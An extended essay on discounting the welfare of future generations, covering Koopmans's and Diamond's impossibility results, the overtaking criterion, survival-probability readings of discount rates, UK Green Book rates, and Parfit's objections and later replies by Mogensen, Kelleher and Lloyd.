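A planner who dislikes choosing T could do without a cutoff and rank endless futures directly. Koopmans found that this has a price. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that a few simple postulates about how someone ranks endless programmes of consumption imply impatience, a preference for having satisfactions sooner, at least for broad classes of programmes. The postulates are roughly these:

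1. Programmes that differ only slightly get similar scores (continuity).
2. Consumption in a given period can make a difference to the score (sensitivity).
3. If two programmes have the same first year, removing it and moving everything else forward by a year does not change which is better (stationarity).
4. The ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others.
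5. There is a best programme and a worst one.

None of these mentions a preference for the present, so the result looks like a proof that logic requires discounting. But it doesn't support a hard cutoff, which violates stationarity. Suppose two programmes differ only in year 21. A planner with a cutoff at year 20 is indifferent between them. If the first year is removed from both, the difference moves into year 20, and the same planner now prefers one of them.

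Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. The best-known result, which Diamond credited to the economist Menahem Yaari, is that no continuous numerical score can both treat all generations equally and always rise when somebody gains and nobody loses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In a simple version of the argument, one generation enjoys a unit of welfare and all the others get nothing. If generations count equally, the stream's score is the same whether that generation is the first, the tenth or the millionth. As the unit moves to later generations, the stream approaches one in which everybody gets nothing, because any given generation gets nothing once the unit has moved past it. By continuity, the stream with no welfare at all must have the same score. But its score should be lower, because one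 generation has lost a unit of welfare and nobody has gained.

This version compares streams one generation at a time. Diamond also considered a stricter measure of closeness, the largest difference in any single generation. By that measure, the lucky stream never gets close to the empty one, and the proof is harder, but the conclusion is the same.

I think the theorems are best understood as limits on what a single number can do with an endless list.

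They give no reason to believe that a person born later matters less, and they do not determine the discount rate, since a millionth of a percent would satisfy the conditions as well as 5 percent would. Chakravarty made a related point about Koopmans's paper in 1960: if a theorist assumes that a best programme exists, time preference may follow from that assumption rather than from anything about people. The problem also disappears if the number of generations is finite, as a speaker in the *Study week* discussion remarked, since each of N generations can then have a weight of 1/N.

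This makes a hard cutoff tempting to someone who objects to discounting. With a cutoff, the planner can count everyone up to T equally and still get a definite answer, but only by giving no weight to anyone after T.

Another way out is to compare plans without giving each a single score. Koopmans looked for such a score in his *Study week* paper, and in the same year the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed what is now known as the overtaking criterion. One plan is at least as good as another if, after some date, its running total of welfare is never lower. The harder of Ramsey's two savings plans passes this test against the easier one because its total is higher at every horizon longer than two years. The planner can rank the two without a discount rate or Ramsey's Bliss. The criterion compares plans at hard cutoffs, but no single cutoff decides the ranking, because it has to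 hold at every long enough T.

The drawback is that the criterion can't rank some plans. Suppose one plan yields 3 and 1 in alternate years, starting with 3, while another yields 2 in the first year and then follows the same 3, 1 pattern. The running totals are 3, 4, 7, 8 for the first and 2, 5, 6, 9 for the second, so the lead changes every year and neither plan overtakes the other for good. There is also no best way to eat the cake under this criterion. A planner who accepts it will sometimes get no answer, but reporting none may be more honest than giving one that depends on whether T is odd or even.

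### Gains after T that cost nobody anything

Graciela Chichilnisky, a mathematician and economist, objected to both discounting and cutoffs. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she calls a way of ranking futures a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some generation after which no change could reverse that ranking. A hard cutoff fits this definition because nothing after T affects the ranking.

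Exponential discounting also fits it, though less obviously, provided that there is an upper limit to how well off a generation can be. Suppose that welfare in each year lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. All the years after year 103 together then count for less than 0.1 of a unit. If one plan is ahead by 0.1 at that point, nothing that happens later can change the result. If it is ahead by only 0.001, later years could change the result until about year 193. The date after which later years cannot change the result therefore depends on how close the two plans are, whereas a hard cutoff sets the same date for every comparison. Without the upper limit the argument fails, so for an exponential planner, enough lives in year 500 could still outweigh ten lives in year 5.

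Chichilnisky's label covers both discounting and a hard cutoff, but they differ in an important way. A discounted total rises whenever one generation gains and nobody loses, however late that generation lives, while a total with a hard cutoff at T leaves out any gain after T. Suppose a city can choose between two linings for its water pipes that cost the same and work equally well for twenty years, but one will start to leak lead in year 21. A planner who discounts at 5 percent, or even 50 percent, chooses the safe lining, but a planner with a cutoff at year 20 has no reason to prefer it.

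This is probably the hardest feature of a cutoff to defend as a moral view. People who favour time preference usually say that later people have a weaker claim when their interests conflict with ours, but here there is no conflict. When two plans are equal up to T, the planner could choose the one that is better afterwards. This tie-breaker would settle the case of the pipes, but a planner who adopts it concedes that later people count for something, and a penny saved before T would still outweigh any amount of lead poisoning after it.

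Chichilnisky's own proposal adds to the discounted total a second term that depends only on how well off people are in the very long run, so neither the present nor the distant future alone determines how plans are ranked. The second term gives no weight to any finite number of generations, and the people of year 500 therefore still have only their discounted weight. If humanity comes to an end, as Chichilnisky expects life on Earth to do, there is no endless future for the term to measure. Chichilnisky answers the worry about a finite world with the turnpike result for the forest, which shows that the proposal and long equal-weight plans lead to similar choices.

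### Making the length of the plan a choice

All these approaches assume that people will exist after T, or at least that the planner does not decide whether they will. Nakano and Nishimura instead let the planner choose how many generations there should be. They use critical-level utilitarianism, on which an additional life makes the world better if its welfare is above a set level and worse if it is below. In their model, a generation that consumes more than 1 unit adds to the total, and one that consumes less subtracts from it.

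The cake problem now has a best plan. With a stock of 150 units, no growth and no discounting, n generations each eat 150/n units, and the plan's total value is n × log(150/n). With 150 generations, each eats 1 unit and the total value is zero. With 300, each eats half a unit and the total value is about −208. The total value is highest, at roughly 55, when there are about 55 generations and each eats about 2.7 units. If the economy is productive enough, the best plan continues forever.

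A very small difference in θ can separate these outcomes. In one pair of their examples without discounting, the best plan is endless when θ is 0.992 but stops after a little under 120 generations when θ is 0.991. The length also depends heavily on the critical level, the consumption above which a generation adds to the total. If that level were 0.37 units instead of 1, the best plan for the stock of 150 would last 150 generations. Planners could not measure an economy, or agree on a critical level, precisely enough to rely on such figures.

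Still, the model's finite horizon involves no pure time preference. Generation 56 gets no cake because adding another generation would leave everyone with less, not because it comes later. The plan is also consistent over time, since a later generation that repeats the calculation with the remaining stock will choose the same end date. Nakano and Nishimura call this an "altruistic termination". That description holds only if the planner can decide that nobody will be born after the last generation. If people are born anyway, the plan leaves them nothing to eat.

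## The end of the world as a probability, 1955 to 2026

Nakano and Nishimura's planner decides which generation will be the last. Real planners cannot decide this and don't know which generation it will be. Economists who modelled lifetime saving had a smaller version of the same problem. Their early models avoided it by having everyone die at a fixed, known date T, as Milevsky recounts in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) made the date of death random.

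In Yaari's model, a person multiplies the enjoyment of each future year by two numbers, the chance of being alive for it and a discount for the delay. Only the product of the two numbers affects what the person does, so an outside observer cannot separate them, as Halevy (2005) points out in *Diminishing Impatience*. A weight of 0.81 on next year's enjoyment could come from a 90 percent chance of survival and a 10 percent discount for delay, or from an 81 percent chance of survival and no discount. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper on the same problem, used survival probabilities alone, so its consumer looks impatient while valuing all years equally.

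A planner who weighs whole generations can do the same, with the end of the world in place of one person's death.

### Every falling weight can be a chance of survival

Suppose a planner thinks the world will end after year 10, year 20 or year 40, each equally likely, and cares equally about every year in which there are people. A life saved in year 5 counts in full, because the world lasts that long in all three cases. A life saved in year 15 counts for two thirds, and one saved in year 30 for one third. Saving 10 lives in year 5 therefore scores 10, and saving 100 in year 30 scores about 33. Anyone who saw only these weights would think the planner valued future lives less.

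The reasoning also works in reverse, for any discount function that starts at 1, never rises and eventually falls to 0. Let N be the last step that the world reaches, and let the chance that the world ends straight after step t be D(t) − D(t + 1), the amount by which the weight drops there. The chance of getting as far as step t is then exactly D(t). If w_t is the welfare at step t, it follows that

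D(0)w_0 + D(1)w_1 + D(2)w_2 + … = the expected value of w_0 + w_1 + … + w_N

because each w_t enters the total on the right only if the world gets as far as step t. The discounted sum is the expected undiscounted sum up to a random end date. (If the weights level off above zero, what remains is the chance that the world never ends.)

The hazard rate has the same formula as the discount rate. If s(t) is the chance of lasting until t, the hazard rate is −s′(t)/s(t), just as the discount rate is −D′(t)/D(t) for a discount factor D(t). Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate this with a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive first and eat them. If the crows have a 5 percent chance of coming on any given day, the bird should value berries that ripen in ten days at about 60 percent of their worth, even though it would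 enjoy them just as much then as now.

With a hard cutoff, the weight falls from full to zero after step T, which puts all the probability of the world ending on a single date. Harrod's atomic explosion would justify such a cutoff if its date were already fixed.

Exponential weights spread the probability of the end over infinitely many steps. The drop in weight after each step is the chance that the step is the last. With a factor of 0.95, that chance is 5 percent for the present step, 4.75 percent for the next and 4.51 percent for the one after. The exponential planner's score is an average over many hard cutoffs, each weighted by its chance of being the real one.

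This world lasts 20 steps on average, counting the present one, which matches the earlier conversion of a 5 percent rate into a 20-step horizon. But it has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of lasting longer, and the steps after the first twenty carry 36 percent of the total weight. The 21.5 lives that the exponential planner counted in year 30 all come from futures in which the world outlasts its average, so a planner who treats the average end date as certain counts none of them.

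### A danger of unknown size

Few people could put a figure on the yearly chance that the world ends. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out how a decision maker should weigh later rewards when the hazard is constant but unknown.

Suppose the hazard is either 1 percent or 20 percent a year, with even odds. The average hazard for the first year is 10.5 percent. If the world survives ten years, the chance that the hazard is 1 percent rises to 89 percent, because about nine in ten worlds last that long at the lower hazard and only about one in ten do at the higher. The average hazard for the following year is then about 3 percent, and after thirty years it is close to 1 percent. The actual hazard hasn't changed, but survival is evidence that it is low. A planner today should therefore use a discount rate that falls with distance into the future.

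Sozou's best-known case allows for every possible hazard λ, with small ones likelier than large ones in the proportions (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that the average hazard is k. If the hazard is λ, the world lasts until t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible hazards, from zero to infinity, gives

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is the standard hyperbolic function. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, who use the derivation for machines that learn from rewards, add that other beliefs about λ produce other discount functions.

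With k = 0.1, the average hazard is 10 percent a year. If the planner knew the hazard was exactly 10 percent, year 30 would have a weight of 0.05. Uncertainty about the hazard raises that weight to 0.25. Year 1000 still has a weight of about 0.01, whereas a known hazard of 10 percent would leave it almost none. This world has an even chance of ending by year 10, but its expected duration is infinite because there is a small chance that the hazard is tiny.

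Sozou's result counts against people who defend a short horizon by saying that little is known about distant dangers. Uncertainty about a constant hazard gives the far future more weight than it would have at the average hazard, and no probability distribution over constant hazards, however pessimistic, reduces the weight of year 21 to zero.

A hazard that rises with time is closer to a cutoff. Human mortality, for example, rises roughly exponentially with age after childhood, as Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825, so the chance of survival stays high for decades and then falls steeply. Halevy shows that people who are unsure how frail they are may still discount at a falling rate, because each year they survive is evidence that they are robust, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. Nobody knows whether civilisations grow more or less fragile with age, because there is only one to observe.

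### What a survivor does next

A belief about when the world will end and a preference for the near future can produce identical weights on the day of planning but different weights later. Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discounts based only on distance in time, only the exponential rules out reversals. His result assumed a world without uncertainty. Halevy extends it to an uncertain lifetime, where the discount for delay must still be exponential but the hazard may follow any pattern.

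This is because the two parts of the weight change differently as time passes. A planner who reaches year 5 knows the world has not ended, and so divides the chance of reaching each later year by the chance of reaching year 5. This raises all the later weights in the same proportion, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Survival does not change a preference for nearness, whose weights start again from 1 at each new present.

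Two planners both use hyperbolic weights with k = 0.1 and can save either 10 lives in year 5 or 30 in year 30. The first cares less about people further in the future, while the second cares equally about everyone but weights later lives by the chance that the world will last that long. At the outset both choose the later scheme, by 7.5 weighted lives to 6.7. If the choice is still open in year 5, the first planner switches to saving the 10 lives, the usual reversal under hyperbolic discounting. For the second, the world's survival to year 5 has raised the chance of reaching year 30 from 25 percent to 37.5 percent (0.25 divided by 0.667), so this planner still chooses the later scheme, by 11.25 to 10.

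Dasgupta and Maskin use the same point to show that Sozou's model cannot explain some familiar behaviour. In an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, people in February would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when April comes they put it off. In Sozou's model they should not change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin say they should become even more determined to do the work early. By strict updating their determination should stay the same, as it does for the fearful planner, whose later scheme leads by 9 to 8 at both dates.

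Some changes of mind come from learning rather than from a preference for nearness. In Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation, a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes at a time. The blackberries contain more calories than the raspberries but will probably ripen later, though either might ripen early. The bird starts at the blackberries. As days pass without early ripening, the chance of it shrinks for both bushes, which reduces the expected calories from the blackberries more because they contain more. Eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries, because of what it has learned from days when an onlooker would have seen nothing happen.

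Doubt also accounts for some of what looks like impatience. Many people would take £100 today over £110 in a year, yet would take £110 in eleven years over £100 in ten. Halevy suggests that they may doubt the promise will be kept. Someone who keeps a promise for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, so the extra year adds little risk. He cites an experiment by Alvin Mahrer, published in 1956, in which children chose delayed rewards more often when they had more reason to trust the person promising them. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* suggests that hyperbolic-looking choices may be the brain's simpler way of combining exponential discounting with the risk of death. This is harder to test because, by the paper's own argument, different models can produce the same choices.

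### Why a rolling cutoff cannot be a forecast

A fixed-date cutoff can reflect a belief about when the world will end. A planner who is sure that everything ends after year 20 expects to reach year 10, so reaching it gives no reason to change the plan.

The belief becomes useless if year 21 arrives. The planner gave that event zero probability, so updating would mean dividing by zero, and it has no other forecast to use. A little doubt avoids this. If the planner allows a 1 percent chance that the world lasts until year 30, a billion lives in that year count as ten million, and the hundred lives count as one. The planner still saves the ten rather than the hundred, but it no longer treats the hundred and the billion alike.

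A rolling cutoff makes no sense as a forecast. In year 0 the planner is certain that the world ends after year 20, in year 1 it is certain that the world ends after year 21, and by year 10 it has been certain of eleven different last years. Nothing happens between one forecast and the next except the arrival of a year the planner fully expected, so it has no new evidence for moving the date.

An exponential planner's expected end date also moves, since it is always 20 steps away. But this planner has a reason to move it, because at each step the world had a 5 percent chance of ending and did not. Only exponential weights can be reused at every new present and still express one belief. If the chance of lasting s more steps is the same after t steps as at the start, then D(s + t) = D(s)D(t), and only an exponential satisfies this for all s and t. Reusing one hyperbolic curve at every new present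 is a milder case of the same fault. To keep the same belief, the planner who feared the end of the world had to lower k from 0.1 to 0.067 after five years.

The two schemes show how a rolling cutoff can lead a planner to make a choice it will regret. With a twenty-year horizon, the planner saves the ten. The hundred begin to count only in year 10, by which time it is too late to save them. The planner could have foreseen its regret at the outset, because its own forecast treated year 10 as certain to arrive.

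A planner who assumes a constant 10 percent chance each year that the world will end also saves the ten, scoring them at 5.9 against 4.2 for the hundred. If the world lasts until year 30, this planner will regret the choice too. But the planner gave that outcome a 4 percent chance and counted it in the score, so the regret is the ordinary kind that comes from losing a reasonable bet.

The rolling planner also disagrees with its successors about how much to save. In the cake problem, it plans to finish all 100 kilos in year 20, but because it replans every year, 36 kilos are left by then. People in year 21 are glad to have the leftover cake, but the planner of year 0 would consider it wasted and would have some reason to lock in its original plan so that its successors could not save anything for year 21.

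A planner might still use a rolling cutoff as a method, and it does almost no harm in an economy with strongly diminishing returns. But anyone who defends the cutoff as a judgment about how long the world will last has to explain why that judgment changes every year without new evidence.

### Where the identity breaks down

Treating a discount as a chance of survival works only if that chance is the same under every plan, and some plans are meant to change it. Suppose the world has a 1 percent chance of ending each year and produces one unit of welfare a year, so the expected total is 100 units. A programme that permanently halves the risk raises the total to 200. A planner who has already turned the 1 percent into a fixed discount rate gets 100 units with or without the programme, and concludes that it achieves nothing. A planner with a cutoff at year 20 makes a similar mistake, because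 they have no reason to fund anything that would help the world survive beyond that year.

Removing the danger for a single year is worth less. If the hazard is the same every year and welfare is steady, a year of complete safety is worth one year's welfare, however large the hazard is. At a hazard of 1 percent, it prevents a 1 percent chance of losing 100 units, so it is worth one unit. At 0.1 percent, it prevents a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000 units, which is also worth one unit. A planner can calculate this value only by counting survival among the results of the plan.

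*Time Preference and Life Cycle Consumption with Endogenous Survival* (Acharya and Balvers, 2004) models individuals whose consumption affects their health and who choose as if their aim were to live as long as possible. Their rate of time preference depends partly on the inverse of their remaining life expectancy. The value of a life in this model is not a sum of separately weighted years, because what a person consumes in one year changes the chance of living through later ones.

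The identity can also mislead when a benefit disappears but the people do not. When the crows finish off the raspberries, the blackbird can eat something else. Halevy calls uncertain lifetime a metaphor that covers broken promises as well as death. Treating the two alike is harmless when one person is choosing between rewards, but a planner has to distinguish them. If a sea wall has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming useless, its protection in year 30 should have a weight of 0.55. A scheme to move the same town inland might deserve a weight close to 1. Both schemes benefit the same people in the same year, so a single discount on year 30 must be wrong for at least one of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit later made this difficulty into a general objection to discounting for risk by date.

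Much the same applies to a planner that cannot forecast beyond year 20. The chance that people will be alive in year 21 may be 99.9 percent, even if the planner cannot tell which of its options would help them. A low weight on year 21 might then fairly reflect how little difference the planner can expect to make, but it is a poor estimate of how much welfare there will be.

The identity also depends on judging uncertain plans by their expected total welfare. A planner who would give up some expected welfare to avoid the worst outcomes needs more than a survival curve to compare plans, because two plans with the same expected total can carry very different risks.

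### Hazard rates in official guidance

Converting a yearly rate into a chance of survival quickly shows whether the rate is believable as a forecast. The table does this for four rates that economists and governments have used. Only the first and third relate to catastrophe.

| Yearly rate, read as a hazard | Chance of lasting 30 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern, on climate change) | 97% | 90% | 61% |
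| 0.5% (Green Book, pure time preference) | 86% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% (Green Book, catastrophic risk) | 74% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% (Nordhaus, on climate change) | 40% | 5% | about 1 in 4 million |

The first rate comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the UK government, and the last from William Nordhaus's 1994 work on the same subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both as discount rates on well-being. Stern's 0.1 percent is a plausible, though pessimistic, annual chance of extinction, and at that rate the hundred lives of year 30 count as 97. Nordhaus's 3 percent would give the world a one in twenty chance of lasting a century, so it can hardly be a forecast of extinction.

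The current edition of the UK's Green Book dates from February 2026. Its supplement, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), lists pure time preference and catastrophic risk separately. The Treasury describes the 1 percent for catastrophic risk as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters, with a small premium because most projects pay off best in good times. Many of these risks would ruin a project but leave the people it was meant for alive. The Treasury does not mean a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, which would give humanity a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

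The supplement draws Sidgwick's distinction between risk and preference more usefully in its rules for long projects. It reports the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a decision irreversibly transfers a lot of wealth from the future to the present. For any proposal that runs beyond 50 years, analysts must repeat the calculation without the 0.5 percent for pure time preference. A benefit of £1 million in year 60 is worth about £147,000 in the first calculation and £192,000 in the second. The Treasury treats the difference as the wealth transfer due to pure time preference.

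Freeman and Groom recommended dropping this second calculation. They wanted each proposal to have a single discount rate. For long projects, they also wanted the undiscounted benefits shown over time, so that people could debate fairness separately. The Treasury published its response on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

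Freeman and Groom's proposals also show that catastrophes can push a discount rate in either direction. The chance of extinction raises the rate, because there may be nobody left to benefit. But a disaster that leaves survivors can lower it, because they would be poorer than people are now and the same benefit would do them more good. Freeman and Groom therefore took half a percentage point off the basic rate to allow for rare economic disasters. For projects that pay off mainly in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended a rate of 1.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for ordinary projects. At those rates, a £100 benefit in year 30 counts as £64 for a pandemic project and £41 for an ordinary one. Their formula has no separate term for extinction.

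## Parfit's objection to stand-ins for time, and those who defend time preference, 1981 to 2026

A sea wall and a plan to move a town inland may protect the same people in the same year but need different discounts for risk. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit based a general objection on this kind of mismatch. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), he listed six arguments for discounting later welfare and rejected all of them. He set out the list more fully in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* and in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote another version, "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), with the economist Tyler Cowen.

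Parfit objected to a discount rate that makes a death or an illness count for less the later it happens, but not to discounting money for inflation. He granted that several of the six arguments point to something that matters morally, but he made the same two objections to them. First, a planner who discounts for time misstates the real reason for giving later effects less weight. Second, that reason is only roughly correlated with time, so the planner will sometimes reach the wrong answer even by its own standards.

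### Six arguments for discounting by date

Parfit objected to the common claim that later effects should count for less because they are less likely to happen. He thought it confused how likely a prediction is to be right with how much weight it deserves if it is right. Predictions about the further future are often less likely to be right, but that is no reason to give the correct ones less weight merely for being about the further future.

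Parfit's example was deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 percent, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. He called this conclusion outrageous. (The figure is nearer 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but the correction doesn't weaken his objection.) Someone might expect a cure for radiation sickness within four centuries, and a great optimist might think deaths from a leak a billion times less likely by then. That would be a good reason to worry less about the later leak, but only because the deaths probably won't happen. Any that did happen would matter as much as deaths next year.

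Predictions also don't become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more reliable. A steel drum of nuclear waste probably won't have rusted through by year 5, but it almost certainly will have by year 500. A planner who discounts the leak by its date gives it the least weight when it is most likely. A hard cutoff at year 20 is an even worse substitute for probability, because rust doesn't stop on a fixed date, as a lease can. The cutoff treats the chance of a leak as zero from year 21 on.

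Parfit found the argument from opportunity costs the hardest to assess. An early benefit can sometimes produce further benefits, as invested money does, so delaying it can mean losing them. But not every benefit produces more. If an airport destroys beautiful countryside, people lose the pleasure of it in year 1 and again in year 30, and nobody could have invested the first year's pleasure to get more later.

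Parfit also considered a policy that may cause genetic deformities in children. If the government will pay each affected child £100,000 and its investments return 5 percent a year, it must set aside about £95,000 now for a child affected next year, but only about £38,000 for one affected in year 20. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, though it is no less bad for the child. If nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the government will pay no compensation and the saving disappears, but an analyst who has built the saving into a discount rate may not notice that it is gone.

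The government would need to set aside about £36,000 for a child affected in year 21, only slightly less than for a child affected in year 20. If it planned only as far as year 20, it would set aside nothing for the later child, even if it had promised to pay.

The argument that our successors will be richer has a similar weakness. An extra pound does less good for someone who is better off, and it may also be fairer to help the poor first. Parfit thought these were good arguments for discounting benefits to the rich, whatever the date. But some later people may be poor, and a discount by date reduces their weight too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, that the future rich should be mainly responsible for the future poor, because helping them would burden people today more than it would burden the future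 rich. That seems a fair way to divide the costs, but it does little for the poor if the rich don't pay. It also can't justify a cutoff, which gives no weight to either group.

Some economists worry that without a discount rate, the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that yields a small benefit to every later generation, without end. Almost any sacrifice by the first generation then seems worthwhile, which Arrow called an "incredible and unacceptable strain". Parfit replied that people who share this worry really believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, and that they can apply this limit directly. If the same outlay today could prevent either a minor catastrophe fairly soon or a major one much later, the worry about sacrifice gives no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a discount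 rate may favour doing so.

A hard cutoff limits sacrifice. If a pound invested today pays 4p a year for ever, a planner with a cutoff at year 20 counts only 80p of the return and does not invest. But the planner also ignores people in year 21 when helping them costs nothing. If two water pipes have the same price and one will start to leak lead in year 21, the planner sees no reason to choose the other.

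Beard and Kaczmarek think Parfit's choice between two catastrophes is too unlikely to matter. In their view, usually only people today can prevent the earlier catastrophe, while later people will have some chance of preventing the later one. This is often a good reason to deal with the earlier one first, but it depends on later people being able to act in time. They may be unable to if the damage is already irreversible when they are born.

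Parfit's fifth argument concerns special relations. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren. Time tracks kinship fairly well, because a family's grandchildren can't all be born before its children. But Parfit thought a discount for kinship should level off. It is hard to see why anyone should care more about effects on the fifteenth generation than on the sixteenth, and remote descendants should not count for less than strangers. He also thought kinship made no difference to grave harms. If fallout from American nuclear tests would kill several people, the government should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

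Discounting by date also affects relatives who are already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, uses the example of a 3 percent rate with generations 25 years apart. At that rate, a planner values the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's. A cutoff has a similar effect. If everyone lives to 85, a cutoff at year 20 includes all the remaining years of a 70-year-old, 44 percent of those of a 40-year-old and a quarter of those of a five-year-old. A planner who adopted the cutoff out of loyalty to family would ignore most of the remaining years of children they already know.

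The last argument is that a democratic government should discount if most of its voters care less about the further future. Parfit said this might bear on whether a government may overrule its voters, but not on whether the voters are right. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and did not care about the foreigners it would kill, their votes would not make the war acceptable. He also considered voters who harm only their own later interests, who might be merely irrational. But most policies also affect children and the people who voted against them. Even a unanimous vote for a cutoff at year 20 would not morally justify it, since people born after the vote have no say in it.

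Parfit concluded that the six arguments could justify a discount rate only as a "crude rule of thumb" that would often go wrong. He compared time with space. People tend to live near their families and fellow citizens, but nobody proposes to discount harms by a fixed percentage per yard. A hard cutoff in time is like a council counting every injury within twenty miles in full and ignoring every injury beyond.

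### What the planner would do if it knew

Parfit's second question suggests that we can test any cutoff by asking whether the planner would count an effect at step T + 1 if it were certain of that effect. A planner that stopped at year 20 for lack of good forecasts should then count the effect, like the one that received a reliable report about year 30. So should one that stopped because it expected the world to end, since it now knows that somebody will be alive in year 21. If the planner still gives the effect no weight, neither ignorance nor the hazard rate can explain its cutoff.

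Suppose a planner at a clinic can use the last dose of a drug to save one person from dying in year 20 or two people from dying in year 21. All three are strangers to the planner, equally well off and equally likely to enjoy the rest of their lives. The costs are the same, and the planner is certain of the results. A planner who still saves the one person can't justify the choice by probability, wealth, kinship or sacrifice, and so has a very strong pure time preference.

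An ordinary discounter, such as an exponential planner with a discount factor of 0.95, passes the simplest form of the test because it gives some weight to year 21. To detect this milder time preference, we have to check whether the planner gives an effect in year 21 as much weight as the same effect in year 20. The exponential planner gives it 5 percent less. It would save the two people in the drug case, but given a choice between saving 100 people in year 20 and 104 in year 21, it would save the 100.

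The test concerns only what a planner values. A cutoff may still be a good method, since the planner's usual forecasts for year 21 may be mostly noise. The test may also be hard to answer honestly, because people who claim to value all years equally may never have considered a case where they know what will happen.

### Partiality that weakens but does not run out

Parfit's critics mostly accept that later lives are worth as much as earlier ones, but they dispute whether this settles how much the present generation should care about later lives.

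Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, criticises the standard philosophical account of economists' weighted sum. Philosophers tend to read the sum as a measure of how good a future is from an impartial point of view, so a weight below 1 seems to mean that later welfare is worth less. Kelleher argues that economists kept Ramsey's mathematics without necessarily keeping his utilitarianism. They can use the weights to express a particular generation's reasons, much as a parent has more reason to help one child than another without thinking that the other child's life is worth less. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, makes a related complaint that philosophers have correctly criticised three of the four reasons for tying discount rates to market interest rates, but have missed the point of the fourth.

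On this reading, a cutoff at year 20 could mean that people today owe nothing to people in year 21, without meaning that those people are worthless. This is less insulting, but someone who holds this view would still have to explain why the duty ends on that date.

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, offers a reason for a gradual discount. People have strong reasons to care about their children, weaker ones to care about their grandchildren, and still weaker ones to care about each later generation of descendants. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. The paper's title comes from Nicholas Stern, who thought that partiality towards nearer generations was the only ethical argument for time preference with any force.

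Mogensen replies to Parfit's point about grave harms with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Diverting it towards a stranger may be permissible, but most people would have a much stronger reason not to divert it towards their own child. So special relations seem to matter to the ethics of harm. Large policies also affect who is born. In a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different climate policy, which makes it hard to say that the chosen policy harmed anyone alive then.

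Mogensen accepts Parfit's other point, that a discount for kinship has to level off. In the 2019 working paper version, the example is a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, which gives a unit of welfare in 500 years a weight of 1/1,710. A planner could justify that weight by kinship only if the planner would also value one member of their own group above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Mogensen suggests in the paper that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight should never fall below 1/500.

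Kinship may give someone in a rich country no reason to prefer providing clean water in a poor country today to preventing climate damage there in a hundred years, because they may have no relatives there at either time. Mogensen answers that humanity can have reasons as a group that its members don't have separately. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person, Zoya, are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of them, but only by working together. Hiroko has no reason of her own to choose Nadezhda's daughter over Zoya, but together the mothers have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, the next generation are the children of everyone now alive, taken together.

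Mogensen credits the philosopher Alex Dietz with an argument that the limit on the discount holds even if the whole of humanity is one family. There are then no living strangers to compare with remote descendants, but that is only an accident. There could have been humans on another planet, and people here should not value one of their own above 1,710 of those humans either.

This argument may not defend time preference at all. Mogensen concedes Parfit's first objection by saying that distance in the family tree is what matters and that time only correlates with it. If the planner holds relationship equal, as the definition of pure time preference requires, Mogensen's reason for discounting disappears. Mogensen also acknowledges that the argument doesn't spare the present generation from large sacrifices, because even at a weight of 1/500 a large enough future population could outweigh everyone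 now alive.

### Nearness in time as a reason in itself

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, whether or not it is accompanied by kinship or anything else. In the main example, someone trapped for life in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people think the person should save the 5,000. A constant discount rate of about 0.26 percent a year would be enough to produce that answer.

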